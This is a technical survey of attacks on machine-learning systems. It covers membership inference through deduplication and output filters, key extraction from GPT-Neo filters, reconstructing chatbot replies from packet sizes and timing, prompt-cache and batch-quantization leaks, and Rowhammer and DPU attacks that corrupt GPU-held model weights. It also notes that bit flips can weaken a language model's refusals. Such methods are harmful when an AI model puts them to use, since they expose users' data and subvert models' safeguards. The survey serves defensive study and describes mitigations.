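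Shuffling performs the multiplications in a random order. With nine weights in a 3×3 kernel, the attacker's prediction matches the right moment only one time in nine, so the correlation falls to about a ninth. Because the number of recordings needed grows with the inverse square of the correlation, the attacker would need about 81 times as many, and ten days of measurements would become more than two years. Adding up the signal from all nine moments can recover some of the correlation, though the random order also makes the running total harder to predict. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues recommend both masking and shuffling but warn, without giving measurements, that the slowdown may be unacceptable in real-time systems.

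They also suggest that the GPU start its running total from the layer's bias, a number it normally adds after the multiplications, instead of from zero. This should add almost no overhead, and the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which for 16-bit values means 4.3 billion combinations. It does not work for Nvidia's 8-bit version, which stores the bias in a different format, or for layers without a bias. EfficientNet's convolutional layers have no biases, so the researchers had to add some to test whether biases leaked.

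Training the victim to resist adversarial inputs reduces what an attacker can do with a copy, as the ResNet-18 test showed, but does not prevent the copying. It also lowered the victim's accuracy by almost ten percentage points in that test.

Shielding can weaken the emissions, but a device's owner can open it and remove the shielding. Nvidia acknowledged the BarraCUDA findings and recommended that users prevent physical access. That is practical for a company running its own servers, but not for one that sells cameras or cars containing its model.

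## Inferring training data and users' prompts

Besides harming a company by copying its model, attackers can harm the people whose data the model handles. They can learn whether a record was in the training data or what a user is discussing with a chatbot. A few of these privacy attacks require hardware access, but many require only an ordinary account or the ability to observe encrypted network traffic.

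### Membership inference as a test on the loss

In the simplest form of membership inference, described earlier, the attacker calls a record a member if the model's loss on it is below a threshold $\tau$. The loss is $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With $\tau = 0.1$, the attacker calls a record with $p_y = 0.99$ a member, because its loss is about 0.01. A record with $p_y = 0.6$ has a loss of about 0.51, so the attacker calls it a non-member.

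The threshold is hard to choose because a record may have a low loss either because the model trained on it or because it is easy to classify. Any decent classifier might give the correct label for a clear photograph of a ship a probability of 0.99. To help tell these cases apart, the attacker trains shadow models with and without the record, in effect setting a separate threshold for each record. If the ship gets 0.99 either way, its low loss is no evidence of membership. If an unusual ship gets about 0.95 from shadow models that trained on it and 0.4 from the others, a score of 0.93 from the victim model is strong evidence that it was in the training data.

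LiRA, a well-known membership inference attack, fits one bell curve to the scores from shadow models trained on the record and another to the scores from those that weren't, then checks which curve better fits the victim model's score. *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) tested LiRA on classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. When limited to wrongly flagging 0.01% of non-members, it identified 2.6% of members.

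The limit on false alarms is strict because most records an attacker might test were never in the training data. If one candidate in 1,000 is a member of the training set, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members produces about ten false alarms for every member.

### Scores read from an internal link

In *Cascade*, Banerjee and colleagues suggest combining membership inference with a hardware leak. The attacker would attach a device to the input/output bus, which carries data between a machine's components, and read the model's confidence scores as they pass. They argue that this attacker would not need shadow models that copy the victim's architecture. They give the idea one paragraph and report no measurements for it.

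The leak would supply $p_y$, but the attacker would still have to choose $\tau$. Even attackers who receive scores directly from the service train shadow models, because a score alone doesn't show how the model would have scored the record without training on it.

An attacker can choose the threshold without training shadow models by collecting records that can't have been in the training data, such as documents written after the model's release, and setting $\tau$ so that only 1% of them fall below it. But this method applies the same threshold to easy and difficult records, and it controls false alarms only if the new documents resemble the ones the attacker wants to test. An attacker with leaked scores can therefore run a simple attack this way, but stronger attacks still rely on shadow models.

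An attacker may not need the scores. The simplest label-only attack guesses "member" whenever the model's answer is correct, but this produces many false alarms if the model is also right about most new records. A better attack measures how far the record is from the decision boundary, since training tends to push the boundary away from the training examples. It uses the same kind of search as hard-label adversarial attacks and takes many queries per record. With a leaked score, the attacker needs only one query per record, so the leak mainly saves queries.

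The scores also have to cross the bus, and they don't if the GPU chooses the answer itself and returns only a label. An attacker who is watching unencrypted traffic when the model loads might instead capture the weights and compute any score on their own machine.

### Leaks from the filters around a model

Debenedetti and colleagues found much stronger attacks that require no hardware access. They call the leaks privacy side channels, although the attacker gets the information from the service's ordinary answers, not from timing or power.

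Developers may surround a model with filters that remove duplicates from its training data, block outputs that repeat that data, or reject suspicious queries. With these filters, how the system treats one person's data depends on someone else's data, and an attacker can exploit this.

#### Duplicate removal

Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a dog was in the training data. The basic attack works as follows:

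1. The attacker gets a copy of the photograph into the training data with the wrong label, "truck".
2. The developer's filter looks for duplicate images and ignores their labels. If the original photograph is in the data, the filter finds a matching pair and deletes both. Otherwise the mislabelled copy stays.
3. The developer trains the model. If the copy is still there, the model learns to call this particular dog a truck.
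4. The attacker submits the photograph and looks at the score for "truck". A high score means that the copy survived, so the original was not in the data. A low score means that the original was there.

A model would almost never call the dog a truck unless it had learned to, so the two cases are far easier to tell apart than in ordinary membership inference.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested 250 target images. They trained each model on a random half of CIFAR-10 plus the attacker's images. The table shows the share of members that each attack identified when it could wrongly flag only 0.01% of non-members.

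| What the filter does | LiRA | Attack using the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes every copy | 2.7% | 98.0% |
| Keeps one copy, and looks only for exact duplicates | 2.7% | 40.9% |
| Keeps one copy, and looks for near-duplicates | 2.9% | 90.4% |

The attack is weaker against a filter that keeps one of a set of exact copies, because half the time the filter keeps the attacker's copy and deletes the original. Adding more exact copies would not help, because they would duplicate each other and the filter would remove them whether or not the original was present.

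Near-duplicates avoid this problem. The filter represents each image as a vector of length 1 and treats two images as duplicates if their similarity, the cosine of the angle between the vectors, is at least $\alpha = 0.9$. With suitable coordinates, the target's vector is $(1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The attacker alters images until their vectors are

$$(\alpha, \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}, 0, \dots), \quad (\alpha, 0, \sqrt{1-\alpha^2}, \dots)$$

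and so on. Each has a similarity of $\alpha = 0.9$ to the target but only $\alpha^2 = 0.81$ to the others. All of them therefore count as duplicates of the target but not of one another. If the target is in the data, the filter removes almost all of them, and if it isn't, they all survive. The 90.4% in the table came from eight such images.

The attack has demanding requirements. The attacker must be able to add training data, which is plausible for a model trained on public web pages but much harder for one trained on a hospital's records. Debenedetti and colleagues also used the scores for the wrong label and trained shadow models to interpret those scores.

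The filter can also undermine differential privacy, a method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any single record. It guarantees, roughly, that adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\varepsilon$. But the usual calculation of $\varepsilon$ starts from the filtered data. In a test with 256 near-duplicates, one original record determined whether nearly all of them stayed in the data, so its influence was much larger than the calculation assumed. When the calculation gave $\varepsilon = 1$, which limits the change in probability to a factor of 2.7, the true value was at least 7.5, which raises that limit to at least 1,800.

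Debenedetti and colleagues still recommend removing duplicates, because models are much more likely to memorise records that appear many times.

#### Blocking copied text

Some services filter a language model's output to stop it from repeating training data word for word. If a passage gets through the filter, it was not in the training data. If the passage doesn't appear, either the filter blocked it or the model assigned it a low probability. The attacker can rule out low probability by repeating the passage in the prompt until any capable model would continue it. If the model still doesn't, the filter is probably blocking the passage because it was in the training data. The attack uses only the model's text output, so hiding the probability scores does not prevent it.

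Debenedetti and colleagues used this attack to estimate when GitHub collected the training data for Copilot, its coding assistant. They sampled changes to a popular open-source project and checked which code Copilot would reproduce with its filter on. Copilot reproduced all the sampled code written after October 2021, which suggests that data collection ended around then. Other OpenAI models of the time had the same cut-off date. The attack worked without knowledge of how GitHub built the filter, but it was sometimes wrong about older code.

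In a second experiment, Debenedetti and colleagues built their own filter for GPT-Neo, a family of open language models, and added 1,000 private cryptographic keys to its list of blocked text. The attack started from the standard header of a key file and tested possible next tokens one at a time. It recovered about 90% of the keys, using around 340,000 queries per key.

The models had never trained on these keys, so all the information came from the filter, and training with differential privacy would not have protected the keys. A provider could reduce the risk by limiting the number of queries or by keeping private text out of the filter's list.

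#### Shared query logs

The detectors described earlier, which look for long runs of similar queries, can also leak information. Attackers can avoid a detector that examines each customer separately by spreading their queries over many accounts. One published design therefore compares queries from all customers. An attacker can then test whether someone else has submitted a certain image by submitting it too and checking whether the detector flags it.

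Debenedetti and colleagues tested 1,000 images that simulated users had submitted and 1,000 that they had not, and classified every image correctly. The attacker must already have the image, or one very like it, so they can confirm a suspicion that it was submitted but cannot discover unknown content. The operator has to choose between a detector that attackers can avoid by using multiple accounts and one that exposes users' queries.

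### Reading replies from packet sizes

Chatbots usually stream their replies, sending each token as soon as the model generates it. Encryption hides the text but not its length. An eavesdropper on the same WiFi network, or at an internet provider, can therefore measure how many characters each token has.

Cloudflare's *Mitigating a token-length side-channel attack in our AI products* gives an example from a reply about Portugal. The packet containing "Port" had a length of 95, and the one containing "ug" had a length of 93. The fixed part of each packet was therefore 91, and subtracting it leaves 4 and 2, the lengths of the tokens. Other services resend the whole reply with each new token. If $|m_i|$ is the size of the $i$-th message, the token's length is

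$$t_i = |m_i| - |m_{i-1}|.$$

A huge number of possible replies would fit these lengths. *What Was Your Prompt?* (Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, 2024) considers the sentence "She has a … and a …", where the missing words are a four-letter noun and a five-letter noun. English has at least 880 four-letter nouns and 905 five-letter nouns, which gives nearly 800,000 possible sentences.

#### Turning lengths into text

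Weiss and colleagues trained two language models to choose among the possible texts. They first split the sequence of token lengths into pieces of roughly a sentence each, using single-character tokens as boundaries. These tokens are nearly always punctuation, because even a short word like "a" normally comes with a leading space. One model predicted the opening sentence from its token lengths. The other predicted each later sentence from its token lengths and the text predicted for the previous sentence. For each sentence, they generated several candidates and kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability.

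The models were trained on GPT-4 replies, so they learned the assistant's stock phrases as well as general English. An attacker can collect such replies from public datasets or as an ordinary customer. Training took about 12 days on one workstation GPU.

Weiss and colleagues tested their attack on the opening sentences of 10,000 test replies, using token lengths calculated from the text instead of measured from packets. The final version of their paper reports that the attack accurately reconstructed 27% of these openings and inferred the topic of 53%, compared with 29% and 55% in the preprint. Weiss and colleagues also demonstrated the attack on real traffic from ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot, where grouped tokens and other noise can obscure the lengths.

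The test for inferring a topic was lenient. A guess counted as a success if a program rated its similarity to the original above 0.5. Weiss and colleagues chose this threshold after asking 100 people whether reconstructed sentences captured the original content or topic. One successful guess replaced "mental focus and productivity" with "weight loss and inflammation" in a sentence about the benefits of certain foods. Another replaced alcohol's effect on "liver function" with its effect on "sleep patterns". In both cases, an eavesdropper would learn the general subject but could be wrong about the detail that mattered.

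The leak reveals only token lengths, from which the trained models predict the words. Their output can be fluent but wrong, and Cloudflare notes that the attacker has no way to check it. Cloudflare reproduced the researchers' examples but found that accuracy varied immensely across other replies and models.

#### Padding the packets

The preprint lists 11 of 16 services as vulnerable, including ChatGPT, Claude and Cloudflare's Workers AI. In March 2024, Cloudflare began adding a field of random length to each message on Workers AI. In the sample it published, the tokens have between 2 and 9 characters and the padding between 2 and 37, so an attacker can learn little about a token from the size of its packet. The attacker can't average out the randomness either, because the service sends each reply only once.

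Cloudflare also added padding to AI Gateway, which forwards its customers' requests to other providers. This protects traffic between the gateway and the customer even if the provider doesn't use padding.

Random padding does not hide when the packets arrive or how many there are. Even the number of tokens can be sensitive. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), cited by Microsoft's security researchers, used it to infer details such as the target language of a translation.

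### Recognising topics from sizes and timing

The attack in Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025) only tries to detect conversations about a topic the eavesdropper has chosen in advance. The eavesdropper trains a classifier to recognise them from the sizes and arrival times of packets. The classifier doesn't have to reconstruct any words, so the attack can work even when a service groups several tokens in one packet.

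Microsoft chose the legality of money laundering as its test topic. A language model wrote 100 versions of questions about it. Microsoft used 80 for training and validation and 20 for the final test, along with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora for comparison. It sent the questions to each service, recorded the encrypted replies, and trained three kinds of classifier on the recorded sizes, times or both.

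For many of the chatbots, the best classifier scored above 98% on a measure that combines precision (the share of flagged conversations that are on the topic) with recall (the share of conversations on the topic that it flags). Microsoft then considered an eavesdropper watching 10,000 conversations, only one of them on the topic. It projected that for many chatbots the eavesdropper could raise no false alarms and still catch 5% to 50% of the conversations on the topic.

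The projection without false alarms goes further than the data can support. If a classifier makes no false alarms in $n$ harmless conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the usual 95% limit). Even with all 11,716 unrelated questions in the test, the limit would be about one in 3,900, or two to three false alarms in 10,000 conversations, which could outnumber the one genuine case. Microsoft acknowledges that the amount and variety of its data limit these estimates. The 20 test questions were also variations on the theme used in training, while real users might raise the topic in the middle of a long conversation about something else.

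The attack could also improve. Microsoft found that its accuracy against one chatbot kept rising with more training data, and an eavesdropper who records several conversations by the same person would have more data to analyze.

By November 2025, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had introduced protections. OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure service add random text of variable length to streamed replies, and Mistral does something similar. Microsoft tested the Azure version and concluded that the attack was no longer a practical risk. Padding changes packet sizes but not arrival times, so this result suggests that the sizes provided much of the signal.

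Users can turn off streaming where the service allows it. An eavesdropper then sees only the total size of the reply and how long it took. A virtual private network (VPN) hides the traffic from others on the same WiFi network, but the VPN operator can still observe it.

### Timing a shared prompt cache

A language model must process the whole prompt before generating the first token of its reply. For each token in the prompt, it computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. If two prompts begin with the same text, the service can store the values for that text and reuse them for the second prompt. This saves computation, so the second reply starts sooner.

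If customers share a prompt cache, a response that starts quickly can reveal that someone else recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. An attacker who guesses the beginning correctly can then guess what follows. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, guessing five tokens one at a time takes at most 250,000 attempts, compared with about $3 \times 10^{23}$ for guessing them together. Many services would be harder to attack because their caches store tokens in blocks, so the attacker must guess a whole block at once.

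*Quantamination* (Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Wu and colleagues (2025) used this timing difference to reconstruct other users' prompts in SGLang and vLLM, two open-source systems for running language models. Microsoft also cites work by Zheng and colleagues (2024) on the same leak and on semantic caches, which reuse results for prompts with similar meanings.

The cache only reveals whether a guess was right, so the attacker needs another way to find good guesses, such as using a language model to rank likely continuations. Network delays and busy servers make each measurement less reliable, and repeating it doesn't help much because the attacker's own guess enters the cache the first time they send it.

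The most direct defence is to give each customer a separate cache. A fast reply then reveals only what the same customer sent before. The provider can no longer reuse computation when different customers send the same long document or instructions, but it still can when prompts repeat within an account. Employees who share one company account would still share a cache, so the company may need separate caches for different users.

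### Leaks between requests in the same batch

Providers also save computation by processing several customers' requests in one batch. Each reply should depend only on its own request, but a common form of quantization makes it depend on the other requests in the batch as well.

Earlier sections discussed quantization of stored weights. Dynamic quantization also rounds the values that pass between layers, and it chooses the rounding scale while the model runs. With 8-bit integers, the scale is

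$$s = \frac{\max(X) - \min(X)}{255},$$

where $X$ contains the values to be rounded. If $X$ covers the whole batch, one customer's values affect how the computer rounds another's.

Suppose the attacker's values lie between −1 and 1. The scale is $2/255 \approx 0.0078$, and a value of 0.5 rounds to 64 steps, or about 0.502. If the victim's values in the same batch range from −3 to 3, the scale triples to about 0.0235, and the attacker's 0.5 rounds to 21 steps, or about 0.494. This small difference carries through the remaining layers and slightly changes the attacker's scores.

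#### How many models have the leak

*Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (Küchler, Petrov and colleagues at ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind, 2025) mainly examines backdoors that an attacker adds to a model. The researchers also checked 1,680 model files from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and found that 269 leaked information between requests without any backdoor. In each case, the cause was an operation that calculates one scale for the whole batch.

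They proved that another 361 files did not leak. They could not reach a verdict on the other 1,050, in some cases because the checking program did not support an operation in the file. The results apply to shared files, not running services, and a leaking file exposes users only if someone runs it with several people's requests in one batch. Küchler and colleagues say the leak may be difficult to exploit.

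#### Recovering another user's tokens

Foerster and colleagues later showed how an attacker could exploit it. The model processes the attacker's request and the victim's together, one token from each at a time. The attacker records the probability of the top token in their own output. They then run the same model on their own machine, pair their sequence with different candidates for the victim's token, and look for the candidate that reproduces the recorded probability. Once they find one token, they move on to the next.

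The attacker could guess each token by trying the vocabulary one entry at a time, which would take about 25,000 tests on average to recover each one. The language model makes this faster by ranking the candidates based on the text recovered so far. Foerster and colleagues tested three small models on passages of up to 20 tokens and stopped any attempt after four hours.

| Model | Victim's text | Attempts finished, out of 100 | Tokens recovered correctly | Tests per token |
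|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-1M | Children's stories | 100 | 100% | 424 |
| TinyStories-1M | Wikipedia | 12 | 99.6% | 8,095 |
| Pythia-70M | Wikipedia | 96 | 99.6% | 1,343 |
| SmolLM2-135M | Wikipedia | 88 | 100% | 985 |

The accuracy figures exclude attempts that timed out. This matters most for the model trained on children's stories, which predicted Wikipedia text poorly, so only 12 of 100 attempts finished. In practice, the attacker would usually recover the model's own reply to the victim, which the model should predict better than outside text.

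Unlike in the token-length attack, the leak here almost identifies the token by itself, and the language model mainly reduces the number of tests. An attacker without a complete list of candidates learns much less. When Foerster and colleagues attacked classifiers of handwritten digits, they nearly always identified the victim's image if it was in their set of candidates. When it wasn't, they guessed the right digit only 10% to 16% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing.

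These experiments used batches of two on the researchers' own machines, not on a live service. An attacker could fill the rest of a larger batch with copies of their own request, but a busy service would probably mix in other customers' requests. Live services also return slightly different probabilities for identical requests. Foerster and colleagues saw this when they sent the same prompt 20 times through OpenRouter, even with random sampling turned off. The attack looks for a match to within one part in a million, so this variation could hide the signal.

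#### Separate scales and automatic checks

Calculating a separate scale for each token removes the leak completely, because one user's values no longer affect how the computer rounds another's. It also tends to make the model more accurate and can run faster on modern GPUs. Fixing the scales before deployment works too. Withholding token probabilities would block the tested version of the attack but leave the requests dependent on one another.

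Many serving systems already use a scale per token for 8-bit integers. But Foerster and colleagues found that, as of April 2026, vLLM still used a shared scale by default when it converted a model to 8-bit floating point at run time. ONNX Runtime and PyTorch, two general-purpose frameworks, also used shared scales by default in their dynamic quantization tools. SGLang offered a shared scale as an option. Operators who rely on the default settings may therefore be exposed to the leak without knowing it.

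The program that Küchler and colleagues used for their survey can detect, before deployment, whether one user's data reaches another user's output. It numbers each user's input and, for each value in the model, tracks the lowest and highest numbers among the inputs that could have influenced that value. If the two numbers differ anywhere in a user's output, data from more than one user has reached that output. Every model took less than 30 minutes to check. The program only handles models in the ONNX format with fixed input sizes, so an operator has to repeat the check for every size in use. It also does not detect timing leaks, such as those from a shared prompt cache.

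## Choosing which stored weights to corrupt

To corrupt a model's weights, an attacker analyses the model to guide an attack on the hardware, which reverses the order of most attacks so far. Rowhammer can flip only certain bits in a memory chip, and few of a model's bits matter much, so the attacker has to find bits that matter and that Rowhammer can flip.

### Why most flips do little

Let $L$ be the model's loss on some test inputs. If one weight $w$ changes by $\Delta w$, the loss changes by roughly

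$$\Delta L \approx \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}\,\Delta w.$$

The first factor is again a gradient, but with respect to a weight instead of an input. A flip does serious damage only if both factors are large and their product is positive.

The size of $\Delta w$ depends on which bit flips. An 8-bit signed integer stores +5 as 00000101, and the top bit counts for −128. Flipping the top bit gives 10000101, which is −128 + 5 = −123. Flipping the lowest bit gives 00000100, or 4. The first flip moves the weight by 128 steps and the second by one. Flipping any one of the lowest four bits moves it by eight steps or fewer.

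The direction of the change also matters. Flipping the top bit from 0 to 1 always lowers the weight, which raises the loss only if the gradient is negative. The table compares flips in three weights that all start at +5, using made-up gradients.

| Flip | Gradient per step | $\Delta w$ | Estimated change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight A, top bit | −0.002 | −128 | +0.256 |
| Weight A, lowest bit | −0.002 | −1 | +0.002 |
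| Weight B, top bit | −0.00001 | −128 | +0.001 |
| Weight C, top bit | +0.002 | −128 | −0.256 |

An attacker would choose the first flip. By this estimate, the last one would improve the model.

Most gradients in a trained network are small, because training adjusts the weights until small changes no longer help much. A random flip will therefore probably hit a minor bit or a weight with a small gradient, or move a weight in a harmless direction.

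The estimate is reliable only for small changes, and 128 steps is half the range of an 8-bit weight, so it is better for shortlisting flips than for predicting their damage. The attacker can then measure the true loss for each shortlisted flip on a copy of the model. If one flip isn't enough, the attacker must rank the bits again, because each flip changes the gradients of the other weights.

### Matching the ranking to the memory

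Flipping one bit changes an 8-bit weight by at most 128 steps, so an attacker may need several flips. *DeepHammer* (2020), an early Rowhammer attack on neural networks, lists the shortest chain of targeted bits its search found for each network. It calls the search "flip-aware" because a highly ranked bit is useless if the attacker can't flip it in memory.

A vulnerable memory cell has a fixed position and usually flips in only one direction. If the top-ranked bit holds a 1 and the available cell flips only from 0 to 1, the attacker has to choose another bit. Every extra flip in a chain needs another suitable cell.

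Floating-point weights make the attacker's choice much easier. The common 16-bit format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten mantissa bits, which hold the number's digits. Changing the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 65,536, so a weight of 0.03125 becomes 2,048. This bit is 0 in any weight between −2 and 2, which includes nearly all the weights in a typical trained network.

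An attacker can target the top exponent bit without calculating gradients. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites an earlier simulation, Terminal Brain Damage, in which flipping this bit in a single weight reduced a network's accuracy by up to 99%. Almost half of the weights were susceptible.

### Corrupting weights in GPU memory

GPUHammer was the first Rowhammer attack on the memory of a separate graphics card. Earlier attacks had targeted CPU main memory, but most commercial models run with their weights in GPU memory. The researchers attacked an Nvidia RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. With the card's error correction off, they searched four memory banks (independent sections of a chip) and found eight bits they could flip.

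They tried four of these flips on five image classifiers with 16-bit weights. Two changed the top exponent bit and two changed mantissa bits. The table compares one flip of each kind.

| Network | Original accuracy | After a top exponent flip | After a mantissa flip |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.66% | 0.10% | 56.66% |
| VGG-16 | 72.22% | 0.08% | 72.22% |
| ResNet-50 | 80.26% | 0.08% | 80.24% |
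| DenseNet-161 | 77.20% | 0.08% | 77.20% |
| Inception-v3 | 69.92% | 0.04% | 69.88% |

Flipping one bit reduced the accuracy of all five networks to about 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among their 1,000 classes.

Lin and colleagues hit weights at random instead of ranking them. They moved the model by a random distance in memory before each attempt, so that the flip hit a different weight, and reported the largest accuracy loss from 50 attempts. When they flipped the top exponent bit, the largest relative accuracy loss, averaged over the five networks, was 20% after two attempts and over 99% after eight. Many weights were therefore poor targets, but the attacker soon hit a good one by chance.

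This method suits simple sabotage, but an operator would quickly notice a classifier that is almost always wrong and could reload the weights. An attacker who wanted the model to fail only on certain inputs would need to choose the weights much more carefully. The method failed on models with 32-bit weights because none of the available flips affected the top exponent bit.

The attacker and the victim must take turns on the same GPU and have data in the same memory bank. The attacker needs only an ordinary user's privileges but must be able to influence where the victim's weights are stored. The researchers did this using a popular memory manager that immediately reuses freed space. They found no bit flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server GPU with a different type of memory, though a stronger attack might still work on those cards.

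Nvidia responded by urging customers to turn on error correction. According to The Hacker News (2025), the company said in its advisory that the risk varied with the memory device, platform, design specification and system settings.

### From flipped weights to control of the machine

GPU Rowhammer attacks published in 2026 mostly target page tables, which record which parts of memory each program may use. In *GPUBreach*, Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) corrupted the page table of their own program on an A6000, again without error correction. The program could then read and write all of the GPU's memory, including other users' data.

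This control is far more useful to an attacker than a few fixed bit flips. The researchers used it to copy a language model's weights from the GPU, and an attacker could use such a copy to rank the weights. The attacker could also write any value to any weight, without having to find a memory cell that flips in the right direction.

They also showed that an attacker can ruin a model's accuracy without changing its weights. They altered one branch instruction in Nvidia's library for matrix arithmetic, which reduced the accuracy of models that used the library from as much as 80% to zero. The attack required no knowledge of any particular model's weights, because the models shared the library.

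GPUBreach then gained full control of the host computer, even with its IOMMU turned on. (The IOMMU is hardware that restricts which parts of the computer's main memory a device can reach.) Two other teams gained control of the host through cards from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A6000, but Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026) notes that their attacks needed the IOMMU to be off. Sims's *New Rowhammer attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* reports that one of these attacks, GDDRHammer, worked on the A6000 and the RTX 3060.

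#### Overcoming error correction

Sources disagree about whether error correction stopped these attacks. Sims writes that it could only slow GDDRHammer, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) say in *GPUThor* that it was enough to stop every earlier GPU attack, because those attacks produced so few flips. The GPUThor attack produces far more. The table compares it with the two earlier attacks from the same group at the University of Toronto.

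| Attack | Cards | Flips per GB without error correction | Tested with error correction on |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 | No |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 | No |
| GPUThor | A4000, A4500, A5000, A6000 | 72,768 to 377,552 | A6000 only |

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits that the hardware uses to check the data. On these cards, each 16-byte block seems to have one byte of check data. That is enough to correct one flipped bit and detect two, but three flips can look like one, causing the hardware to "correct" the wrong bit.

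More flips make double errors much more common. If $n$ flips fall at random among $N$ blocks, the expected number of blocks with two flips is about

$$\frac{n^2}{2N}.$$

A gigabyte contains about 67 million blocks. GPUHammer's 16 flips would produce a double error in about two out of every million gigabytes. The 377,552 flips that GPUThor caused on the A5000 would produce over 1,000 double errors in every gigabyte. GPUThor examined a quarter of a gigabyte on that card and found 306 double errors, compared with the formula's prediction of about 265.

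The A6000 was the only card the researchers tested with error correction on, because the cloud provider that supplied the others did not let customers turn it on. In four memory banks, they caused 94 errors that the hardware detected but couldn't correct, and one triple flip that it silently miscorrected. They used such errors to crash the GPU and to take control of the host. The paper demonstrates taking control with error correction on only for the A6000, although The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* says the attack did so through all four cards.

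Despite these results, an attacker can't easily corrupt chosen weights while error correction is on. A double error makes the GPU stop all its programs within about 10 milliseconds, so the service goes down instead of continuing with bad weights. To change a weight silently, the attacker needs three vulnerable bits in the same 16-byte block. The hardware then flips a fourth bit, which may have an effect the attacker didn't want. The greater danger is that the attacker gains control of the memory and overwrites the weights directly.

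#### Nvidia's advice and the cards at risk

Nvidia published a new security notice on 21 August 2026. According to a summary by OSG (2026), which supports shared computing for research, error correction should not be treated as a complete mitigation. Nvidia also recommends turning on the IOMMU, monitoring memory errors and reviewing how customers share GPUs. A driver update alone won't solve the problem, because the weakness is in the hardware.

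The four cards are common in workstations and available from cloud providers. Lin and colleagues found no flips on the newer GDDR6 cards they tested, or on those with HBM, the memory in server GPUs such as the A100 and H100. Providers of the largest language models mostly use server GPUs, so these experiments are better evidence of a risk to smaller services. The negative results don't show that the other chips are immune, because newer memory has its own error correction, which can hide single flips from researchers.

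### What the attacker must know to rank the bits

Calculating $\partial L/\partial w$ for every weight requires the architecture, the weights and some suitable inputs. An attack that depends on ranking weights by this gradient is therefore white-box, even if the Rowhammer step requires no knowledge of the model.

An attacker usually can't use a copy trained on the service's answers to choose which bits to corrupt. The order of the units in a layer doesn't affect the answers, so a copy could behave exactly like the victim but store its weights in a different order. The first bit of weight 1,000 might be the best target in the copy, but weight 1,000 in the victim might do something else.

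A partial leak of the weights is more useful, because it preserves their positions. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight subtracts 128 if the bit was 0 and adds 128 if it was 1, so the attacker needs to know only that bit to calculate the effect. DeepSteal, described earlier, used Rowhammer to recover about 90% of these bits for ResNet-18. The attacker would still have to estimate the gradients on a reconstructed model, and errors in the other bits could change the ranking.

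An attacker could also use a public base model to help choose weights. If a company fine-tunes one without reordering its units, the weights keep their positions and many may change only slightly. Suppose fine-tuning changes a weight from 5 to 6. Flipping its top bit still subtracts 128, so $\Delta w$ stays the same. Only the gradient is uncertain, and it could be quite different if the company has trained the model for a new task. Converting the model to another number format would also change which stored bits matter.

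Some of the attacks above avoid the requirement for white-box knowledge, each at a different price:

- GPUHammer needed to know only the number format, but it hit weights at random and could cause only crude damage.
- GPUBreach's altered library did not require the weights, but the attacker first had to gain control of the GPU's memory.
- GPUBreach could also read the weights from memory, which makes a white-box attack possible without any prior knowledge of them.

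The last two replace an assumption about what the attacker knows with a much stronger one about what the attacker can access. An attacker who can write to all of a GPU's memory no longer needs to limit the number of bit flips, but still has to know which changes would produce the desired behaviour.

Besides reducing accuracy, bit flips can weaken a language model's refusals, according to work that Lin and colleagues cite.

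An attacker normally has to run a program on the victim's machine to cause the bit flips. Banerjee and colleagues outline a less direct attack, in which a malicious prompt exploits a software bug to make the service repeatedly access its own memory.

### Altering weights through a management component

In October 2026, Scripps News carried a CNN report on an attack that altered a model's weights without Rowhammer. The security company Eclypsium demonstrated it on an Nvidia computing platform, but said other hardware could be vulnerable too. In one test, the researchers greatly increased the probability a model assigned to a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another, a model generated advice for a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

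The attacker does not start from the model's public interface. They generally need to be on a network from which they can reach one of two components:

- a data processing unit (DPU), a chip that handles tasks such as networking and encryption for a server, or
- a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small computer that lets administrators manage a server remotely.

Certain security settings also have to be off. An attacker who gains access to the DPU can then read and change the server's memory directly. According to Eclypsium, this takes less than a minute and the model's user notices nothing.

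This attack goes well beyond the random damage in the GPUHammer experiments, because the models still gave plausible answers. The attacker can both read and write to the memory, so the same access can be used to obtain the weights and change them. The CNN report doesn't say which models the researchers used, how they chose the weights or how many they changed, so it is hard to judge how precisely they could control the answers or whether the models became worse at other tasks.

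An Nvidia spokesperson told CNN that the company had reviewed the "hypothetical scenarios" and found nothing "the industry wasn't previously aware of". The spokesperson added that strong memory access protections can block the attack. Eclypsium agreed that protections exist but said how well they work depends on how operators configure and use them.

The two positions are compatible. Joe FitzPatrick, one of two outside experts who reviewed the work for CNN, called the attacks fundamentally the same as other direct memory access attacks and saw no reason to doubt the results. Nvidia's security team had also studied management controllers, and *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* reports 18 vulnerabilities in their firmware and nine working exploits. Lyakhov, a researcher at Eclypsium, has separately presented a way to compromise an Nvidia DPU and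 use it to attack its host server's memory. The demonstration is new mainly in what the attacker did to the model after reaching the memory.

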